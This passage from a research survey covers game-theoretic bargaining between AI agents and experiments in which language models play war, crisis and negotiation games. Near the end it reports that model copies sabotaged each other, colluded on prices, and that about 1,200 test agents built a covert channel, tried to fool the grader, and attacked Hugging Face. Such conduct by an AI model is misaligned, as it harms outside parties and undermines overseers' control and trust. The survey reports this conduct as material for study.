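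Because neural networks are hard to read, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents agents' strategies as ordinary code. A language model repeatedly rewrites one agent's code in response to the others'. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. Agents in such tasks gain little by betraying each other, so these results show that the method helps agents coordinate, but not that it would stop them from defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

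## Incompatible commitments and ways to soften them

Reading each other's programs helps agents only if their commitments are compatible. Two agents that have bound themselves to incompatible demands will end up in conflict, even if both would have preferred almost any deal to fighting.

### The race to commit

Suppose the laboratory's agent and the weather agent are equally strong and must divide the cluster's 100 hours. Each asks for either 40 or 60 hours. If the requests total 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for, and any unclaimed hours go to waste. If both ask for 60, they clash and each ends up with 10.

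| | Weather agent asks for 40 | Weather agent asks for 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory's agent asks for 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Laboratory's agent asks for 60** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

If the laboratory's agent visibly binds itself to 60 before the weather agent chooses, the weather agent's best reply is 40. But the weather agent would gain just as much by binding itself first, so both have a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that care only about consequences want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous.

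An early commitment works only if the other agent learns of it before making its own. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. They could add a clause that drops the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. But such a clause gives the other side a reason to demand more, so each may leave it out.

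Agents that only want to resist bullying can run into the same problem. In an example from Kokotajlo, one AI system commits to punishing anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution gives them, and another does the same for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The risk-averse bargainer discussed earlier would get 33 per cent of the prize under the first solution and 38 per cent under the second. Each side could therefore make a demand that it considers fair but the other treats as bullying.

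If neither agent sees the other's choice, the symmetric equilibrium of the demand game is mixed. Let p be the probability that the other agent asks for 60. Asking for 40 gives an agent 40 for certain, and asking for 60 gives it

60(1 − p) + 10p = 60 − 50p.

These are equal when p is 0.4. The agents then clash 16 per cent of the time and get an average of 40 hours each. They lose an average of 20 hours, 12.8 to clashes and 7.2 because neither agent claims them.

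An agent can discourage early commitments by sometimes refusing to give way. If the weather agent answers a commitment to 60 by also asking for 60 slightly more than 40 per cent of the time, the laboratory's agent expects slightly less than 40 from committing, so it would do better to ask for 40. However, this policy deters only an agent that knows about it before committing. Against one that has already committed, the weather agent averages about 28, which is less than it would get by giving way.

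### DiGiovanni's model of bargaining

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes how agents might arrive at their commitments. As in a program game, each agent eventually chooses a program, in this case its bargaining procedure. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise, it might accept no less than half and fight if the two sides disagree.

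The model has two phases, separated by a time T, when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to. Before T, an agent can do any of the following:

- **Commit to limits on its program.** It might rule out accepting less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor. Partial commitments like these let it settle some things early and leave the rest until it has learned more. It makes each commitment verifiable, but news of it may take time to reach the other agent.
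- **Open or close an information channel.** Through a channel, such as a server both agents trust, it can learn what the other has committed to.
- **Prepare.** It can think about more strategies, or develop better ways of making commitments and controlling information.

After T, the agents bargain by credibly reporting their demands and what they will do if talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a fight. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If they commit to incompatible demands, each does what it said it would do if talks failed.

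An agent may have a strategic reason to close a channel, even though it then learns less. Suppose the weather agent wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet make it credible. In the meantime, the laboratory's agent might bind itself to a high demand, but only if it expects the weather agent to see this and give way. The weather agent closes its channel to try to show that it can't be influenced. However, the laboratory's agent might do the same, and each would then commit without seeing the other's commitment.

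DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, because they make commitments while still uncertain about each other, and their guesses may be wrong. In the demand game, an agent should ask for 60 if it thinks the other is less than 40 per cent likely to do the same. If both agents put this probability at 30 per cent, each expects 45 hours from asking for 60, so both ask for 60 and they clash every time, compared with 16 per cent of the time in equilibrium.

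The agents also don't have to commit simultaneously, have fixed abilities, maximise expected utility or follow any particular decision theory. But the model does make several simplifications:

- Every commitment is fully credible.
- The agents have no private information.
- Only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no explicit role.
- The model doesn't represent the strategic choices of the agents' human developers.

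DiGiovanni doesn't expect imperfect credibility or private information to change much about which remedies are most promising. Either could still change how often agents fight, since an agent might bluff, or test a commitment it doubts. The model has no payoffs or theorems, so it gives no estimate of how often commitments will clash.

### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't agree on who should get the larger share, they may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, studied players who each leave a game to a representative and can't predict how the representatives will play it. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play game G. A modified game G′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on G if

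uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i, with certainty,

where uᵢ is the player's own utility function, which may differ from the one it gives its representative.

In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back, and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so by default both have armies and the payoffs are:

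| | B demands | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same except that conflicting demands would give each country 1 instead of −3. The countries therefore tell their commissions not to raise armies, but to act as if conflicting demands would still give each country −3. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives the same ones.

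The commissions now face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, they now lead to a harmless dispute. Otherwise, the countries' payoffs don't change. Neither country needs to know how likely war was.

This argument assumes that representatives never choose strictly dominated actions, and that removing those actions doesn't affect how they play. It also assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the names and context of actions can matter in practice, and that the assumption about dominated actions may fail if the representatives can make further commitments. They also prove that players can reach any safe Pareto improvement in a program equilibrium if default play gives each player at least its threat point.

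Sometimes only one player has to change its instructions. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. By default, the first robot tries to steal the resource, and the second protects it with checks that reduce its own owner's payoff. The first robot's owner forbids it to steal, but tells it to choose between projects as if it were still stealing and facing checks. The second robot then has no reason to check. Whichever projects the robots choose, each owner's payoff is at least 1 higher than it would be by default.

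These instructions deliberately make an agent's preferences differ from its principal's. Over the four outcomes still open to the two commissions, each commission's utilities have a correlation of only 0.38 with its country's. On Sourbut and colleagues' measure, individual alignment falls from 1 to 0.44, yet neither country is ever worse off. A principal can therefore benefit from an agent that doesn't fully share its preferences.

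### When a softer clash leads to higher demands

The demand game shows why the commissions have to treat a harmless dispute like a war. Suppose the two agents on the cluster make clashes less wasteful, so that each gets 20 hours from a clash instead of 10. If they keep making the same demands, they still clash 16 per cent of the time, and each gains 1.6 hours on average.

But asking for 60 is now less risky. It gives an agent 60 − 40p, which equals 40 when p is 0.5. In the new equilibrium, clashes rise to 25 per cent and each agent's average payoff is still 40. The same thing happens if clashes become milder still:

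| Each agent's hours after a clash | Average if demands stay the same | Clashes if demands adjust | Average if demands adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 16% | 40 |
| 20 | 41.6 | 25% | 40 |
| 30 | 43.2 | 44% | 40 |
| 40 | 44.8 | 100% | 40 |

The average in the last column never changes because asking for 40 always gives an agent exactly 40, and an agent that mixes must expect the same from both requests. (In the last row, asking for 60 is never worse than asking for 40, so both agents can ask for it every time.)

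In the vector model, softening the clash makes the agents look less aligned. The correlation between their payoffs falls from 0.69 to 0.50 when a clash leaves each with 20 hours, because their shared interest in avoiding a clash is weaker.

Instructions like those given to the commissions would preserve the gain. If a clash leaves each principal with 20 hours but each agent values it at 10, each agent still asks for 60 hours with probability 0.4, and the principals average 41.6 hours each.

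### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use programs that can read each other instead of representatives with altered goals. A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary program, called its default. When two renegotiation programs meet, they do the following:

1. They work out what their defaults would do against each other.
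2. If the result is inefficient, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
3. If the proposals match, they carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they do what their defaults would have done.

A renegotiation program follows its default against any other kind of program. Two sides heading for war might renegotiate by agreeing to a lottery for the territory, in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war.

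Renegotiation can improve an outcome and still leave it terrible. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half of the influence over those values, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if these clash, both agents try to seize power without using the device.

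An agent might worry that others will take advantage of its willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume each player is certain that, if the two programs don't agree on an improvement, the other player's program will treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default. Under this assumption, renegotiation never lowers a player's expected payoff, even if the player has mistaken beliefs about which program the other will choose.

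However, the programs still have to agree on which improvement to make. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *selection problem*. For example, after a clash in the demand game, the laboratory's agent might propose 60 hours for itself and 40 for the weather agent, while the weather agent proposes the reverse.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by having each program propose a set of outcomes. In the demand game, the laboratory's agent would accept any outcome that gives the weather agent exactly 40 hours and itself between 40 and 60. The weather agent makes the same offer with the roles reversed. The two sets overlap where each agent gets 40 hours, so that outcome replaces the clash. The offer doesn't reward the weather agent for demanding 60 hours, because it could have had 40 by asking for 40.

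Their main theorem generalises this argument. Each player gets at least the lowest payoff it could have in any Pareto-efficient outcome, under these conditions:

- The players choose their programs independently, and each program can read the other exactly.
- Each program can make its proposals depend on the other's, so that offering a modest outcome doesn't cost it a better one.
- Players are certain that others won't punish them for renegotiating in this way or for offering the extra outcomes.
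- When the sets overlap at several outcomes, a shared rule picks an efficient one. Adding outcomes that both players like at least as much as the current pick can't make the new pick worse for either.
- A player that expects the same payoff with or without an extra offer makes the offer.

The payoff floor is 40 in the demand game, but only 1 in the earlier game of Chicken, where a collision gives each agent 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that the players may get no more than the floor.

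In the demand game, the floor helps most when agents misjudge each other. Two overconfident agents that both ask for 60 would now get 40 each instead of 10. But with the floor, neither agent risks anything by asking for 60, as the last row of the table shows. If both therefore always ask for 60, their average payoff is no higher than in the original equilibrium.

### Whether demands really stay the same

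DiGiovanni's agenda proposes two tests for whether an agent is using the prospect of a softer clash to demand more. An agent meets *participation independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made without the other agent taking part in the improvement. It meets *foreknowledge independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made knowing in advance that the other agent wouldn't take part. DiGiovanni describes both as working definitions.

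The demand game shows how participation independence and foreknowledge independence differ. Suppose the agents expect clashes to leave each with 20 hours, and so ask for 60 half the time. They satisfy participation independence because they choose simultaneously, so neither agent's demand depends on what the other actually does. But they violate foreknowledge independence, because each would have asked for 60 only 40 per cent of the time if it had known that clashes would still leave each with 10 hours.

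This violation can hurt agents that reject the improvement. If one of them still asks for 60 with probability 0.4 and meets an agent that does so with probability 0.5, they clash 20 per cent of the time instead of 16, and each clash leaves them with only 10 hours. Renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence when players choose simultaneously, but don't guarantee foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

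Altering a representative's goals limits the representative's own demands, but the principal may still behave differently beforehand. The agenda quotes Oesterheld's concern about someone who plans to give an AI system such goals in 20 years and, because of that plan, makes many decisions differently until then. Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the basic argument, which is that even if a safe Pareto improvement is better than the default instructions, a player might prefer some third set of instructions to both.

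DiGiovanni also lists weaknesses in the proof of the payoff floor. Agents may not choose simultaneously, although unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on this. They may be unable to verify how another program would have behaved in other circumstances. An agent may also rely on crude information, such as whether its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against opponents that do.

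The most direct problem is that the published program offers the floor even to an opponent that renegotiates more aggressively, so the opponent risks little by doing so. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would fix this but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

### Selling the cost of conflict

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose a way to keep the original incentives even though the agents really do receive more. The agents play a *token game*, in which their requests have no effect of their own, and commit beforehand to what they will do after each combination of requests. They can also sell an outsider the right to whatever a clash would have wasted. In the demand game, this would work as follows:

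1. The agents commit to putting all 100 hours to use, whatever they request.
2. After the requests, each agent keeps only the hours it would have received in the original game. For example, each keeps 10 after a clash.
3. The buyer gets the rest, which is 80 hours after a clash, 20 if both agents ask for 40, and none otherwise.

A buyer who expects the original equilibrium values this right at 0.16 × 80 + 0.36 × 20 = 20 hours. If the buyer pays that much and the agents split it equally, each agent's average rises from 40 to 50 hours. The agents have no reason to change their demands, because each gets the extra 10 hours whatever the two of them demand.

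The agents must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by committing to clash. The buyer must also have no influence on the agents' requests, and the price must stay hidden until both agents have made them. If an agent saw a high price earlier, it might treat it as evidence that the other agent will ask for 60.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorems imply that payments between the two agents alone would not be enough here. When one agent gets 60 and the other 40, they already use every hour, so neither can gain without the other losing. To preserve the incentives, a new game may only rescale each agent's payoffs and add a constant. Any such change that keeps both 40 and 60 the same also keeps every other payoff the same.

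Many other games do allow improvements through payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced larger improvements, and substantially more often, than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make the selection problem harder, because the players could bargain over how to share the gains.

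### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal given to an agent to divert threats from what its principal cares about. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking a shop unless the shop's AI agent withdraws from the local market. The owner can make the agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the adverts. The rival can then threaten to burn its money instead, and the agent is as likely to give in as before. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the shop is not harmed.

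The rival loses no bargaining power, so it has less reason to resist this change than it would to resist a policy of never giving in to threats. But if the agent treats both threats exactly alike, the rival has no reason to choose the harmless threat to burn money. The agent may therefore have to give in slightly more readily to threats to burn money, or slightly less readily to ordinary ones. The rival also has to believe that the goal is real.

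The order of decisions matters too. An agent that already has the surrogate goal has no reason to take a harder line, because it wants to avoid provoking the rival into burning money. But an owner who sets the agent's demands after arranging for threats to be harmless does have a reason to make those demands tougher.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had three versions: an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

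Even measuring the models' normal behaviour was difficult. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers adjusted the basic prompt to get more varied and sensible responses, then compared four methods:

- **Simple prompting:** the prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
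- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to respond to threats to burn money as it would to ordinary threats.
- **Three steps:** the model first checks whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version in a separate context. The final response therefore can't be influenced by the knowledge that the original threat was harmless.
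- **Three steps with trained translation:** this works the same way, but uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

They also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The table shows the main results, with both three-step methods together:

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
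|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step methods also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of ability. Simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it more often refused to answer, but didn't affect GPT-4's performance. Oesterheld and colleagues preferred the three-step approach because it had the fewest side effects. With GPT-3.5, though, it produced valid results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model refused to rewrite many of the threats.

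These models are far behind current ones, and the fine-tuning, all on GPT-3.5, dates from April 2024. The task was simpler than most real disputes. Every threat to burn money clearly matched an ordinary threat, and the models could only give in or refuse. A real target might instead run adverts to limit the damage, and it is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be. No agent made the threats in the experiment, so it also didn't test whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

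## What language models do in these games

Language models are a practical way to test the theory because they already act on people's behalf and researchers can run the same game with them hundreds of times. Earlier sections described the programs that models write for open-source games and their responses to surrogate goals. Other experiments have tested whether models start fights, keep their word and reach good deals. Evidence also comes from a real incident in July 2026, when more than a thousand agents found a way to communicate and used it.

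### War in a repeated security dilemma

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a language model play a repeated *security dilemma*, in which each side has reason to attack for fear that the other will attack first. In each period, the agents choose simultaneously between attacking and doing nothing. An attack ends the game, so nobody can retaliate later. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best outcome for an agent is attacking a passive opponent, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while passive.

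In the baseline version, two agents play for an unknown number of periods and can't communicate. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them post public messages. Each of four models played 20 games of each version, or 320 games altogether. The table shows the percentage that ended in war:

| Model | Baseline | Third agent | Known end | Messages |
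|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period, which fits the theory well. Suppose that in each period an agent gets 5 if it attacks alone, 3 if neither attacks, 1 if both attack and 0 if only the other attacks, and that it gets nothing after the game ends. Lasting peace is an equilibrium if the chance of another period is always at least 40 per cent. Attacking at once is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects an attack gets 1 by attacking and 0 by waiting. But no pure-strategy equilibrium has a war that starts later. If both agents expected war in the next period, each would get at most 3 + 1 = 4 by waiting and 5 by attacking now. War should therefore start immediately or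 never, as it did in 79 of the 80 baseline games. The theory doesn't predict which of the two will happen, and the models differed greatly in how often they went to war.

With a third agent, peace is still an equilibrium but a riskier one. Suppose an agent expects lasting peace to be worth 6 in total. With one opponent, it should hold back if that opponent is less than 50 per cent likely to attack. With two, it should hold back only if each is less than about 29 per cent likely to attack. Part of the 16.3-point increase in the share of games ending in war comes from having one more agent that might attack. If every copy had attacked independently and as often as in the baseline, the share would have risen from 65 to about 71 per cent. Most of the remaining increase came from Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline.

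Every game with a known final period led to war, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. The standard explanation is *backward induction*. Attacking is better in period ten because there is no future to protect, so peace in period nine protects nothing either, and so on back to the start. This argument works with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the prompt only ranked the outcomes, which isn't enough to support it. If attacking a passive opponent were worth 3.5 instead of 5, an agent in period nine would get 4 by waiting and only 3.5 by attacking, so war would start in period ten. That happened in only one game. The models often wrote out the textbook argument for attacking at once. They may have recognised a familiar problem without checking whether its usual solution applied.

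Messages don't bind anyone or change the payoffs, so immediate war remains an equilibrium when agents can talk. Chupilkin attributes the drop in wars from 65 to 42.5 per cent largely to what agents said, such as their pledges and proposed rules. But agents could read messages only from the second period onwards, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first. Almost all of the drop therefore happened before any agent had read a message. The expectation of being able to talk, or the mention of messages in the prompt, must have made the agents more peaceful.

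### How much depends on the wording

The prompt doesn't specify whether payoffs add up over the periods. If each agent receives a single payoff for the whole game, attacking immediately is never worse than waiting, and it is surprising that 35 per cent of baseline games stayed peaceful. If payoffs add up over a long game, both agents do much better by keeping the peace. In their written reasoning, GPT-5 stressed avoiding the worst outcome, while Sonnet stressed a continuing stream of peaceful periods. The two models may have interpreted the prompt differently, in which case the gap between 95 and 0 per cent is weak evidence of how aggressive either one is.

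Chupilkin found that the ranking of the four versions stayed the same when any one model was left out, but didn't test other prompts. Chupilkin argues that there is no natural population of prompts to sample from, and that trivial wording changes could alter the game. This is a fair reply to a demand for identical results under every phrasing, but a less convincing reason not to state how the payoffs accumulate.

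Other evidence suggests that a prompt's wording can matter as much as the game's structure. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compared prompts that described the same payoffs as a business matter or as sharing between friends. Across three models and four games, the friendly version raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points, a larger effect than messages had in the security dilemma. This estimate comes from reconstructed results of earlier work, with a conservative adjustment. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also concluded that additional information in the prompt can fairly easily influence how models play.

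Averages can also hide whether a model has a strategy. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that average cooperation may change because play has become more random, even if the model's underlying tendency has not changed. GPT-5 Mini's baseline war rate of 75 per cent, for example, is the same rate two agents would produce by tossing coins.

### Signals and commitments in simulated nuclear crises

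*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in a much richer conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then simultaneously announced an intended action and chose a real one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

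Players lose nothing by making an announcement, so it should carry weight only if the speaker has a reputation to protect. At the lower levels of escalation, when little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. It exceeded its announcements 70 per cent of the time at the middle levels and 60 per cent at the highest. Its opponents had a record of this but didn't adapt. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it exceeded them at every level.

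GPT-5.2 kept its word about as often as Claude, but its behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It was restrained in the four games without a deadline and lost them all to the other models. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, and the median of its most extreme actions rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, often doing less than it had announced. On the next turn it ordered a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Whether or not GPT-5.2 planned this, its opponent had relied on past restraint to predict future restraint, and past restraint is weak evidence once the incentives change. Patell and Guest's model of reassurance raises the same problem for states whose intentions may change.

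The models also reasoned explicitly about commitment, Claude in 85 per cent of its games, Gemini in 71 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 62 per cent. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns and Claude on 14 per cent, while GPT-5.2 never did. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that seeming irrational can make an otherwise unbelievable threat credible. But public announcements in this simulation weren't binding, so a model could understand the value of commitment without being able to commit.

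Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included warnings as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The scoring may be a simpler explanation. Every game ended with a winner, and an agent whose only goal is to win is playing a zero-sum game, which has no bargaining range.

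Twenty-one games are also too few to separate a model's own tendencies from the effects of the scenarios. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have caused some of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and in some scenarios they stated that the opportunity might not come again. Some of the strategic reasoning may therefore have been role-play.

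### Bargaining with a privately informed buyer

In bargaining games, researchers can compare models' play with a calculated equilibrium. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a seller can make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers these equally likely. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. They get nothing if they fail to agree, and a deal is worth less the later they reach it. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

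The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side plays a best response given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's offers according to the rules of probability. When the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts the first offer, while one with low demand refuses and makes a counteroffer. Refusing reveals that the buyer's demand is low, much as continuing to fight can reveal a state's strength. In equilibrium, the two sides take an average of 1.25 rounds to agree.

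The models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains, but took 2.98 rounds. Newer and larger models bargained for longer and made better deals:

| Model tier | Agreement | Share of possible gains | Rounds | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
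| Older baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

Under the discount factors in the prompts, delay leaves the models with only 66 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium. But a round between two programs takes seconds, so the loss is real only if each round reduces the expected gains for some other reason, such as a risk that the talks break down.

Private information slowed these negotiations but hardly ever prevented a deal. This is encouraging, though the game made agreement fairly easy, because some contract would always benefit both sides and they had ten rounds to find one. By contrast, in the earlier example where private information caused a fight, agent A could make only one demand.

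The theory also broadly predicted who got more. In Rubinstein's model, the more patient side gets the larger share, and the patience that the prompts assigned explained 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. Shares also differed by the company that made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. If both sides knew the demand, Rubinstein's formula would give the buyer an average of about 43 per cent in the same settings. As a seller against other companies' flagship models, Qwen's flagship kept only 27 per cent, although it was among the most efficient at finding good contracts.

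Liang and Xu point out that a principal can instruct its agent to bargain as if it were more patient than the principal really is. But in the experiment, both agents were given each other's discount factors as facts. In a real negotiation, every principal would want its agent to seem patient and could easily instruct it to, so the other side would have little reason to believe that the patience was real. The instruction could still make an agent hold out longer, which would hurt the principal if delay really does make the deal worth less to it.

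### What a high deal rate hides

When two language models bargain, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from one side's mistakes or the other side's skill. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore tests 13 models against a simulated opponent that follows a fixed rule. The opponent has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance. A language model writes the opponent's messages but doesn't influence its offers. Since the researchers know the rule, they can calculate the best strategy against it. Each model negotiated the price of an item 1,800 times, as buyer or seller.

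In a third of the cases, no price could satisfy both sides, and the models almost never made a deal. When a deal was possible, every model except the much older GPT-4o-mini reached one more than 93 per cent of the time. But these models captured very different shares of the bargaining range, from 52 to 69 per cent. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the highest deal rate, 99.9 per cent, and the lowest share. Claude Opus 4.6 made deals slightly less often and had the highest share. A trivial program that gave up 30 per cent of its remaining room with each offer also closed 99.9 per cent of the possible deals, but captured 39 per cent of the range.

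All 13 models did worse when the opponent's messages contained useful clues about its stance, losing between 1 and 6 percentage points of the range. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much and pressure made their play brittle. These losses were mistakes, because the opponent follows a fixed rule and a rational bargainer could have ignored the clues. Information can hurt a rational player if it changes what the opponent does, as in the earlier example of an AI that revealed a defender's strength.

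Better information about the opponent didn't reliably help. On every turn, the researchers gave some models the exact probabilities of the opponent's possible types, calculated from its behaviour so far. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best strategy, and made GPT-4o-mini perform worse. When the researchers revealed the opponent's actual type, Opus 4.7's gap disappeared, so its problem was handling uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini still had nearly all of its gap because it couldn't use the information even when nothing was uncertain about the opponent's type.

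The ranking of models changed little when the researchers used real price histories from Amazon. In the terms of delegation games, this benchmark measures individual capability, since it compares a model with the best response to one particular opponent. It can't show what happens when the opponent is also learning.

### Copies with incompatible instructions

In many of these experiments, both sides ran on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes copies of a model that made considerable efforts to sabotage each other. Anthropic assigned three copies of a Claude model to the same computer program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Anthropic tested each Claude model in 120 four-hour runs.

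Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing it on purpose. Copies disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a competitor's. This resembles a hypergame, because each copy mistook colleagues with different instructions for hostile opponents. Striking first also had an advantage, since a copy that locked the others out could finish its own version undisturbed.

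With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked out the others and then restored their access. In several runs, Mythos 5 copies agreed to test whose version performed best, and the losers gave up their assigned goals. Such a contest can settle a dispute over something the parties can't divide, as drawing lots would. But the copies still had to agree on a test, and the one working in the programming language Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. This form of cooperation also required two of the three agents to stop doing what their users had asked.

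In other experiments in the same series, copies cooperated at the expense of outsiders. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10. In the one-shot version of this game, competition drives the price down to about that cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

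Anthropic also reproduced something close to the cluster example. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with automated requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

The incident in July 2026 involved copies with compatible goals. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string, or flag. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. The most detailed outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by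 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They mainly wanted to learn how the exercise's scoring worked so that they could fool it. They had found a way to calculate every flag, but believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. They called agents that had seen their flag this way "poisoned". OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags.

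Some agents took part in what METR calls *self-risking experiments*. For example, agents volunteered to crash the software they were supposed to attack, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version. If it didn't, the volunteer would almost certainly fail its own exercise. Some agents crashed or ended their own runs while passing useful information to the others. Other agents recruited volunteers, looking for those with little budget left and arguing that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose.

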